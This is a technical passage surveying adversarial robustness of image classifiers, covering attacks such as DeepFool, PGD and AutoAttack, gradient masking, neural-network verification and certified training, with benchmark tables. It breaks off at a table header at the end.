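DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's prediction with perturbations that averaged about one five-hundredth of the image's length. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has a length of roughly 200 on the 0–1 scale, so the average perturbation is about 0.4 if the lengths were measured on raw pixels. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly shorter than those from the 2013 search and took much less time to find. For Network-in-Network, DeepFool took about a second per image on a laptop, compared with more than 50 seconds for the 2013 search.

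The fast gradient sign method gave changes 3.5 to 25 times as long as DeepFool's. Part of this gap arose because the researchers used one step size for the whole dataset, the smallest that caused 90% of images to be misclassified, so most images received a larger step than they needed. On some datasets, even a very large step failed to change every prediction. The method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits ℓ∞ better than ℓ2. When the researchers measured both methods in ℓ∞, relative to the largest pixel value, the gap shrank to a factor of two to three. For Network-in-Network, the figures were 0.008 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the fast gradient sign method.

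A loose bound can also hide a real change in the radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network-in-Network model further on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, then measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The DeepFool estimates showed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data. The fast gradient sign estimates did not show this loss and overstated the effect of the training.

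### Why DeepFool's changes are too long

The shortest change that reaches a smooth boundary ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) checked DeepFool's output for both properties.

They first shortened each change while keeping its direction. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the success rate dropped sharply only once the changes were cut to about 90% of their original length, so many of the original changes had gone past the boundary. This happens when the lead falls faster than its gradient at the image suggests. In the earlier example where the lead is 2 − 2t − 2t², DeepFool stops after one move and returns 1.02, although a search back along the same line would find the boundary at 0.62.

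The changes were further from ideal in direction than in length. For a small LeNet, the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular to the boundary was 0.89, where 1 is ideal. For ResNet-18 it was 0.14, so the change ran almost parallel to the boundary. For WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, it was 0.21.

Their fix, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the prediction changes, computes the perpendicular to the boundary there, and keeps only the part of the total change that lies along it. This can shorten the change but never lengthen it. If the shortened change no longer alters the prediction, DeepFool starts again from that point. The cosines rose to 0.72 and 0.80 on the two larger networks. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, the median ℓ2 size fell from 0.15 to 0.10, using 32 gradient computations per image instead of 14. The result is still only an upper bound, because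 another part of the boundary can be closer even when the change meets the boundary at a right angle.

### Other minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack that refines the weighted objective of the 2013 search. Its penalty for not changing the prediction is based on the difference between two class scores, and it rewrites the pixel values in terms of unbounded variables so that an ordinary gradient method can be used. It is slow because it still has to search for a good weight.

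Later attacks avoid that search. DDN steps along the gradient, then projects the result onto a sphere around the original image. It shrinks the sphere when the current point is misclassified and enlarges it when it isn't. FMN extends this to other norms. FAB projects onto a linearised boundary, as DeepFool does, but also pulls each step back towards the original image. ALMA adjusts the penalty weight as it runs, using a method based on Lagrange multipliers.

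Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*. Nearly all of the top performers normalise or project the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the step length. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size.

### Measuring a radius with a fixed-radius attack

Many attacks fix a size ε and search for a change no larger than ε that alters the prediction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss, and moves the point back into the ball of radius ε whenever a step takes it outside. The attack either succeeds or fails at that ε.

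To get a radius from this, Cinà and colleagues start at ε = 1 for ℓ2, or 1/255 for ℓ∞. They double ε when the attack fails and halve it when the attack succeeds, until they have both a success and a failure, and then bisect the interval between them. They allow ten runs per image. If an ℓ2 attack succeeds at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and fails at 0.125, the six remaining runs narrow the interval to a width of about 0.002.

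Only the upper end of that interval bounds the radius, so bisection can give a precise number that is still far too large.

AutoAttack, the standard tool for robustness leaderboards, combines four fixed-radius tests. Two run APGD, a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically, with different losses. The other two are FAB and Square, which needs no gradients. Since AutoAttack reports only robust accuracy at one ε, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each network and joined the results with straight lines. The resulting curve estimates the distribution of radii but doesn't give a radius for each image.

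Comparisons of networks at a single ε depend on which ε is chosen. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks built to resist attacks moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ℓ2 ranking. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack put robust accuracy at 20.3% for ℓ2 perturbations of size 3, while their combination of minimum-norm attacks reduced it to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was about as strong as their combination.

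They also suggest saving computation by rejecting a new network if a quick attack on it already gives a lower curve than a thorough attack on an established one, because further queries can only lower the new network's curve. This comparison only shows which network has the lower measured curve under their attacks. The established network could still have smaller true radii, because a better attack might lower its curve even more.

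### Radii after ordinary training

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven attacks on the same two ordinarily trained networks. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of each attack's changes to the images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Gradients | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
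| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

The median ℓ2 radius is therefore at most about 0.09 on both networks. SuperDeepFool's designers ran the comparison, which is a reason to doubt its ranking of the attacks. This matters less for the bound, because the length of any change that alters the prediction is an upper bound on the radius, whoever finds it.

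A change of length 0.09, spread evenly over all the input values, shifts each by about 0.4 of a step on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 0.06 of a step for ImageNet. Rounding the altered image to 8 bits could undo such a change, so these figures describe networks that receive unrounded inputs. Even the largest radii are small, since the same researchers report that AutoAttack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to zero at an ℓ2 size of 0.5.

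On ResNet-50, the DeepFool figure is about 0.15% of a typical image's length, close to the 0.19% found with DeepFool for GoogLeNet in 2015. The newer attacks lower it to about 0.05%, so the lower figures for ImageNet come more from better searches than from more fragile networks. DeepFool's results also vary between experiments. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) reports an ℓ2 size of 0.209 for an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. The two experiments may have used different images, trained weights or summary statistics.

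These ℓ2 results constrain the ℓ∞ radius only loosely. If the CIFAR-10 median of 0.09 were exact, the median ℓ∞ radius could be between about 0.4/255 and 23/255. If the brightest pixel in each image is close to 1, the 2015 ℓ∞ measurements on CIFAR-10 fall inside that range, at about 2/255 for Network-in-Network and 4/255 for LeNet. Both networks in the table are convolutional, so their radii can't be assumed to hold for vision transformers or for CLIP-type models, which learn from images paired with text.

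### How far attacks disagree

On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, every attack except DeepFool gives a median between 0.09 and 0.13. This may be because the boundary is close in many directions, so different searches can find different changes of similar length. Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary repeatedly around 100 CIFAR-10 images, each time in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. With an ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction.

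The medians differ more on ImageNet, where the Carlini–Wagner median is more than twice the smallest one, and they can differ much more on networks that resist attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested an MNIST network trained for provable robustness and got medians of 1.26 with ALMA, 3.34 with FAB and 5.31 with DeepFool. When they cut ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100, its median grew fourfold.

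Cinà and colleagues summarise such differences with an optimality score. For each image, they take the shortest distance that any attack found. An attack that matches all of these distances scores 100%, and one that never does better than the largest of them scores zero. The score compares averages, and an attack can score high despite a sizeable error. Suppose the shortest known distances average 0.10 and the largest is 0.50. An attack that averages 0.12 scores (0.50 − 0.12) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 95%, although its distances are on average 20% longer than the shortest known. An attack that averages 0.23 scores about 67%.

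On an undefended WideResNet-28-10, ALMA scored 98.9% in ℓ2, DDN 98.0%, FAB 96.9% and DeepFool 67.2%. Across the benchmark's five CIFAR-10 networks, bisection with APGD tied with DDN for first place in ℓ2, at 92.9%, and came within 0.1 points of first place in ℓ∞.

An attack's implementation can affect its score as much as the choice of algorithm. DeepFool scored 67.2% on the undefended network in one library and 47.9% in another. On ImageNet, one version of APGD averaged 95.9% in ℓ2 and another averaged 36.2%, though the two used different losses by default. Some implementations return the last point they reached even when an earlier one was closer to the image, so Cinà and colleagues' benchmark records the best point from each run.

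### Gradient masking

Nearly all of these attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking can make them find only large perturbations or none, which makes the radius look larger than it is.

Cinà and colleagues documented this for k-Winners-Take-All, a CIFAR-10 defence that keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which units are in the top k. The network's outputs then jump, so the gradient at a point is a poor guide to the outputs nearby. The table compares ℓ2 optimality scores on this network and on the undefended one.

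| Attack | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with bisection | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 83.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| ALMA | 98.9% | 37.6% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 0.9% |

Using only FAB or DeepFool would have greatly overestimated this network's radius. A likely reason is that both attacks divide the lead by the size of the gradient to decide how far to move, so a misleading gradient makes them move the wrong distance. APGD uses the gradient only for direction and sets its step length separately.

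A common check on an attack is to remove the limit on the size of the change and see whether the attack succeeds on every image. It should, because replacing the image with a correctly classified one from another class always alters the prediction. On the provably trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed this check, succeeding on only 4.6% of images. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, DeepFool passed with a success rate of 100% and FAB nearly passed with 98.2%, but the changes they found were far larger than necessary, which only a comparison with other attacks revealed.

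Researchers can also check for results that would be impossible if the search worked properly. A larger ε should never lower the success rate, since it permits every change that a smaller one does. An attack that uses gradients should not do worse than one that uses only the scores, such as Square, or than adversarial examples made for a different network. If the distances keep shrinking as the number of iterations grows, the search has not finished.

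Masking could cause all gradient attacks to miss closer misclassified points, so comparing these attacks with one another is not enough. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their collection, which contains only gradient-based attacks, doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain parts with no usable gradient. The same caution applies to the 95.8% for APGD, because the distances that define a perfect score also came from gradient-based attacks.

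## Lower bounds and exact values from verification

A lower bound on the robustness radius requires a proof that no input within some distance changes the prediction. Programs called verifiers take a network, an input x and a distance ε, and try to determine whether any input within ε of x gets a different prediction. If a verifier proves that none does, the radius is at least ε. If it finds a counterexample, the radius is at most ε. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it never returns "unknown". Incomplete verifiers are faster, but they often can't prove that a prediction is stable even when it is. Complete verifiers also leave some questions open when they run under a time limit.

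Most published results concern ℓ∞ changes and networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

### Why exact computation is hard

In 2017, Katz and colleagues built an early verifier called Reluplex and proved that the verification question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

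The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way. Each starts from a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true.

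In one such network, a unit computes ReLU(c − a − b) for the clause above. This penalty equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so two more units per variable compute a second penalty, a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. The predicted class's lead is the sum of all the penalties. With every input at 0.5, the lead is positive, and changes of at most 0.5 per input can bring it to zero only if the formula has a solution. A program that could always decide quickly whether the boundary lies within 0.5 of that point could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

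The problem remains hard even if a few misclassified points are allowed. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) proved that deciding whether the share of misclassified inputs in a ball stays below a threshold is PP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

These results describe the worst case. Trained networks are not logic puzzles, and verifiers can settle many questions about them.

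### Bound propagation through two units

Incomplete verifiers mostly work by bound propagation, which computes a range for each unit in turn, from the input to the output. Take an image with two pixels and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to them. The network has two hidden units,

z₁ = ReLU(d₁ + d₂) and z₂ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂)

and the predicted class leads its only rival by 0.6 − z₁ − z₂. The task is to prove that the lead stays positive when neither pixel changes by more than 0.25.

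The simplest method propagates intervals through the network, layer by layer. Both d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 0.5. The lead is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4, which doesn't prove that it stays positive. The bound is loose because it allows both units to reach 0.5 at once, but z₁ reaches 0.5 only when d₁ = d₂ = 0.25, and then z₂ is zero.

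Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's input h lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

Here the line is (h + 0.5) / 2 for both units. Adding the two lines gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + 0.5)/2 + (d₁ − d₂ + 0.5)/2 = d₁ + 0.5

so d₂ cancels. The sum is at most 0.75 and the lead is at least −0.15. That is tighter than −0.4, but still not a proof. The true minimum is 0.1, so the prediction is in fact stable. The same calculation for any ε gives these results:

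| Method | Lower bound on the lead | ε up to which it proves stability |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 − 4ε | 0.15 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.6 − 3ε | 0.20 |
| Exact minimum | 0.6 − 2ε | 0.30 |

In larger networks, the method also needs a line below the ReLU curve, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, improves these slopes by gradient ascent. Only units whose input can be either positive or negative need bounding lines. The others, called stable units, are exactly linear within the ball and add no error. Unlike a global Lipschitz bound, bound propagation therefore uses each unit's behavior near this particular image.

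### Exact answers by splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting on the unstable units. If unit 1 in the example is inactive, then z₁ = 0 and z₂ is at most 0.5, so the lead is at least 0.1, which proves this case. If unit 1 is active, z₁ equals d₁ + d₂ exactly, but the line for unit 2 still gives a lower bound of only −0.15 on the lead. Splitting this case on unit 2 gives two cases, each with a lead of at least 0.1, so the proof is complete after three cases. With n unstable units there may be 2ⁿ cases, so a verifier needs good bounds to finish most branches early.

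Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the same problem to a general-purpose optimiser. They described each unstable unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ h − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0, and setting a = 1 forces z = h. Allowing fractional values of a between 0 and 1 gives back the linear relaxation. Verification time depends heavily on l and u. On one convolutional MNIST network, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with a symmetric range wide enough to contain both.

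The optimiser can minimise the size of the change directly, but bisection works with any verifier. In the two-pixel example, bisection starts from the range 0 to 0.5. A complete verifier returns a proof at 0.25, counterexamples at 0.375 and 0.3125, and a proof at 0.281, so the radius lies between 0.281 and 0.3125. The largest ε with a proof is the critical ε.

### How far fast bounds and attacks miss the exact value

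Tjeng and colleagues compared exact distances with the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers, using 100 MNIST images and small networks. In ℓ∞, the best lower bound averaged less than half the exact distance to a chosen wrong class. For a network that was robust up to 0.1, these verifiers could prove robustness only up to about 0.05. The gap grew with depth.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, found closer bounds on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 units. The nonzero bounds were between 44% and 100% of the exact radius. A complete query took 11 seconds on average and an incomplete one less than a second.

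Exact verification can also be used to measure how often attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image was vulnerable for a small convolutional MNIST network trained to resist changes of 0.1. Changes of that size could overturn the network's correct prediction on 2.5% of all test images, and projected gradient descent (PGD) found counterexamples for about nine in ten of these. For a version of the network trained and tested at 0.4, PGD found counterexamples for only 57% of the vulnerable images. PGD was most likely to miss when an image's robustness radius was close to the permitted size. Stronger attacks now exist, so current miss rates are probably lower.

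### Critical ε for twelve MNIST networks

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured the radius almost exactly for more than two thousand image-network pairs. They used 12 fully connected MNIST networks common in verification research, all with ordinary training. For each network, they kept the images it classified correctly from the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images.

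For every pair, they searched a grid of 200 ε values from 0.001 to 0.399 with a branch-and-bound verifier and a limit of one hour per query. Ordinary bisection stalls whenever a query is slow, so they used k-binary search, which runs k queries at once. With k = 2, two values split the remaining range into thirds. A proof at the larger value or a counterexample at the smaller one makes the other query redundant, so the program can cancel it. On the training images, this reduced the average waiting time per pair from 2.7 hours to 1.9. Every value of k they tried gave the same critical ε.

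Only 2.6% of pairs had an unanswered query between the largest ε at which robustness was proved and the smallest ε with a counterexample. For the others, the radius is known to within one grid step (0.002). The computation took about 8,100 processor hours.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy | Lowest critical ε, test | Mean, training | Mean, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 669,000 | 99.6% | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
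| net_256x2 | 269,000 | 99.5% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| net_256x4 | 400,000 | 99.0% | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| net_256x6 | 532,000 | 97.8% | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| relu_6_200 | 319,000 | 96.9% | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| relu_3_100 | 89,000 | 96.8% | 0.003 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| relu_6_100 | 119,000 | 96.8% | 0.009 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| relu_3_50 | 42,000 | 96.2% | 0.005 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| relu_9_100 | 150,000 | 95.6% | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
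| relu_9_200 | 440,000 | 95.6% | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| relu_4_1024 | 2,913,000 | 94.1% | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| nn | 269,000 | 75.7% | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.027 |

The mean radii on the test set range from 0.027 to 0.068, or about 7 to 17 gray levels on the 0–255 scale. The perturbation of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST in 2014 is roughly four to nine times as large. Accuracy does not predict the radius well here, since the most accurate network has one of the smallest mean radii.

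Radii also vary widely between images for the same network. The smallest radius of relu_4_1024 on the test images is less than a twentieth of its mean. As a result, which of two networks is more robust can depend on ε. Counting only the training images that a given network classifies correctly, robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 is 100% for the network net and 93% for relu_4_1024. At ε = 0.04, it is 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024.

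Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in robustness radius between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. The mean radius is slightly lower on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, which hints at a small difference. But the same images were used for all 12 networks, so the results are not independent, and the test images may be a little harder. Training on an image doesn't seem to push the decision boundary much further away from it.

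### Log-normal or normal

The critical ε values were consistent with a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks, all except net_256x4. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so the values are all positive and most are fairly small, with a long tail of larger ones. Bosman and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves.

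Passing this test with fewer than 100 images is modest evidence for a log-normal distribution. When the researchers repeated the measurement on 400 other images for five of the networks, the test rejected log-normality. They attribute the rejection to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. The curves for 100 and 400 images look similar, so the log-normal is probably a good approximation but not exact.

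Liu and colleagues reported that the radii of correctly classified inputs often follow a normal distribution. They computed exact radii only for their small network and used lower bounds from an incomplete verifier for larger ones. Such bounds can be close to the radius for one image and less than half of it for another, so the distribution of the bounds may have a different shape from that of the radii.

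A normal distribution also fits poorly with the spread that Bosman and colleagues measured, because it would include negative radii, which are impossible. For relu_9_200, the training mean is 0.072 and the standard deviation 0.038, so a normal curve would give about 3% of images a negative radius. For nn, the figure would be about 9%.

It is unclear why the distribution should be log-normal. Bosman and colleagues cite earlier work that found nearly log-normal gradients in ordinarily trained networks. If the margin were also log-normal and independent of the gradient, then the estimated radius, which is the margin divided by the gradient, would be log-normal too. Nobody has tested whether this explains the result.

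Both groups left misclassified images out of these distributions. Liu and colleagues measured misclassified images separately and found much smaller radii. In their small network, the proved bounds averaged 0.023 for ten correctly classified images and 0.006 for ten misclassified ones. At least on MNIST, then, wrong predictions tend to be less stable than correct ones.

### The same image in different networks

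Networks rank the same images differently by robustness radius, so the radius does not depend only on the image. Bosman and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across pairs of networks, it averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The training figures ranged from 0.18 for `net` and `relu_4_1024` to 0.82 for the similarly built `relu_6_100` and `relu_6_200`.

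Some images therefore have smaller radii in most networks, but the radius also depends heavily on the network. The nearest wrong class often differs between networks too. An adversarial example that fools two networks doesn't show that their radii at that image are similar, because it may lie just past one network's decision boundary and far past the other's.

### Adversarially trained and convolutional networks

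Bosman and colleagues also measured networks trained on adversarial examples. The table gives some of their results on MNIST test images. The last column is the share of images with an unanswered query between the largest proved ε and the smallest counterexample. Where that share is high, the mean is only a lower bound.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean critical ε | Unanswered queries |
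|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | ordinary | 75.7% | 0.03 | 5% |
| nn | fast gradient sign, 0.2 | 91.0% | 0.17 | 31% |
| nn | PGD, 0.3 | 80.2% | 0.27 | 35% |
| relu_4_1024 | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.07 | 19% |
| relu_4_1024 | fast gradient sign, 0.2 | 97.8% | 0.22 | 36% |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD, 0.3 | 78.2% | 0.29 | 31% |
| convMedG | ordinary | 98.6% | 0.13 | 78% |
| convMedG | PGD, 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.13 | 99% |
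| convMedG | PGD, 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.29 | 100% |

In the two fully connected networks, adversarial training raised the mean at least threefold, and the whole distribution shifted upwards. These gains were proved by verification, so they are not an artefact of weak attacks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already used verification to show that adversarial training made a small MNIST network more robust to every possible attack.

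The convolutional results are harder to interpret. Training convMedG at 0.1 hardly changed the mean proved lower bound, but the average gap between that bound and the distance to the nearest counterexample found grew from 0.016 to 0.053, so the true mean radius could have increased. The ordinarily trained version's lower bound of 0.13 is nearly twice the highest mean among the 12 fully connected networks.

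The log-normal pattern mostly disappeared. The test rejected it on test images for all four adversarially trained versions of nn and relu_4_1024. The average gap between the bounds was only 0.003 for these networks, so the radii themselves probably have a different distribution. The test also rejected it for both ordinarily trained convolutional MNIST networks, but their gaps were larger, so the bounds may be distributed differently from the radii. On traffic signs, however, one fully connected network passed the test after adversarial training but not after ordinary training.

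### What size of network verifiers can handle

The number of unstable units affects the running time more than the total number of units does, as Tjeng and colleagues measured on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLU units | Unstable, on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
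| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |

The large network has ten times as many units as the adversarially trained one, but took a third of the time to verify. Certified training tends to produce networks whose bounds are tight.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annual competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. It grew to 11 teams and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 benchmarks include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and up to 19 convolutional layers, and verifiers have 100 seconds per image. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but it has just 18 problems, and some of them change a single pixel. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters and accuracies of about 60%.

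Verifiers can leave some questions unsettled even for networks in the competition. Ladner and colleagues also report that α,β-CROWN, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about six convolutional networks with certified training. The unsettled share was highest, at 14%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255.

A completed proof can still be wrong, because verifiers can contain bugs and most of them model networks in exact real arithmetic, while networks run in rounded arithmetic. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find.

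Ordinary training does nothing to keep units stable, and the errors from relaxing unstable units build up from layer to layer. Measuring a radius is also harder than answering a single query at a small ε, because bisection ends with queries close to the boundary, where proofs and counterexamples are both hard to find. With α,β-CROWN and an hour per query, Bosman and colleagues could not close the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the radius for 76% of images on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with only 5,000 units.

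They tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 ResNet with about 14,000 units. For 19% of the test images, no query succeeded. For the rest, the proved lower bound averaged zero to three decimal places, and the smallest counterexample was on average 0.004 further out. The average ℓ∞ radius on those images is therefore at most about 1/255, which is the smallest nonzero ε they tested. For much larger networks with ordinary training, attacks still give upper bounds, but verifiers give no useful lower bounds.

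## Networks designed so that their radius can be proved

Researchers can design a network so that a good lower bound on its radius is easy to compute, rather than train it in the ordinary way and verify it afterwards. Certified training adjusts the weights until an easily computed bound becomes tight. Lipschitz-bounded architectures limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Randomised smoothing replaces a single prediction with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Each method reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

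### Training on interval bounds

Adversarial training reduces the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified training reduces an upper bound instead. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), works as follows for each training image:

1. Let every pixel vary by ε in either direction and propagate these intervals through the network.
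2. Find the lowest lead over each rival class that the intervals allow.
3. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss as if these were the network's real leads, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

If all the lowest leads are positive, the network has a proved ℓ∞ radius of at least ε at that image. Training is unstable if ε starts at its full value, so ε normally starts at zero and grows. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 run with CROWN-IBP, a related method, that raises ε steadily to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data.

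The two-pixel network used earlier to explain bound propagation shows why this reduces accuracy. At ε = 0.25 its lead never falls below 0.1, which corresponds to a worst-case loss of 0.64, but the interval bound on the lead is −0.4, which gives a loss of 0.91. IBP therefore penalises this network as if it could be fooled, and training keeps changing weights that are already good enough. The error in the intervals grows with depth, so deeper networks face a larger unnecessary penalty.

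### Why looser bounds often train better

Linear relaxation gives a bound of −0.15 for the same network and a loss of 0.77, which is closer to the truth. Even so, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) found that none of the tighter relaxations consistently trained better networks than plain intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that training with intervals gives higher certified and ordinary accuracy than training with DeepPoly, a standard linear relaxation.

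The likely explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. DeepPoly places a line below each unstable ReLU unit, with a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. If a unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.49, the slope is 0 and the line stays at 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end to 0.51, the slope becomes 1 and the line drops to −0.5 at its lowest point. The loss can therefore jump, and the gradient does not indicate that a jump is near. Other relaxations avoid jumps but make the loss very sensitive to the weights. Interval bounds vary continuously and have neither problem.

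Interval training also changes the network so that its interval bounds become tighter. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library that trains and tests the main methods under the same conditions, found that certified training produces networks with sparser activations. This is consistent with the earlier MNIST measurements, in which certified training left far fewer unstable units than adversarial training.

Tighter bounds are still better for the final proof, so researchers usually train with interval bounds and then verify the finished network with a much tighter method.

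### Combining intervals with attacks

Newer methods reduce the unnecessary penalty by mixing interval bounds with adversarial examples. SABR propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole region. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss at an adversarial example. In the two-pixel network, MTL-IBP with an interval weight of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.66, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.64.

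These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier that checks the trained network, usually with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, add a teacher to this training method. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student network of the same shape to match the teacher's class probabilities. The student receives an adversarial version of the original image given to the teacher. An interval loss keeps the student easy to verify. The table compares this method, AD-CERT, with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, in per cent. CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but matches its internal features instead of its class probabilities.

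| Method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |

At a radius of 2/255, the newer methods add about eight to nine points of certified accuracy over IBP and 10 to 14 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, they add at most 0.6 points of certified accuracy, although clean accuracy still improves by four to seven points.

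Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reached a similar conclusion after tuning IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search. They compared each method's full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, instead of a single setting. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, achieved some of the best trade-offs. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP did. *CTBENCH* had already reported that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably once the older ones are properly tuned.

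The absolute figures are probably also a little too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos point out that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set, and name *CTBENCH*, the source of most figures in the table, as an example. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned on separate validation images, every method's trade-offs on the CIFAR-10 test set became worse.

### Certified and attacked accuracy after certified training

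The true robust accuracy at a given ε lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy that remains after an attack. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their certified networks, and the last column gives the gap between these two accuracies in percentage points. This gap is the share of test images for which neither the attack nor the verifier succeeded.

| Dataset and ε | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Unresolved |
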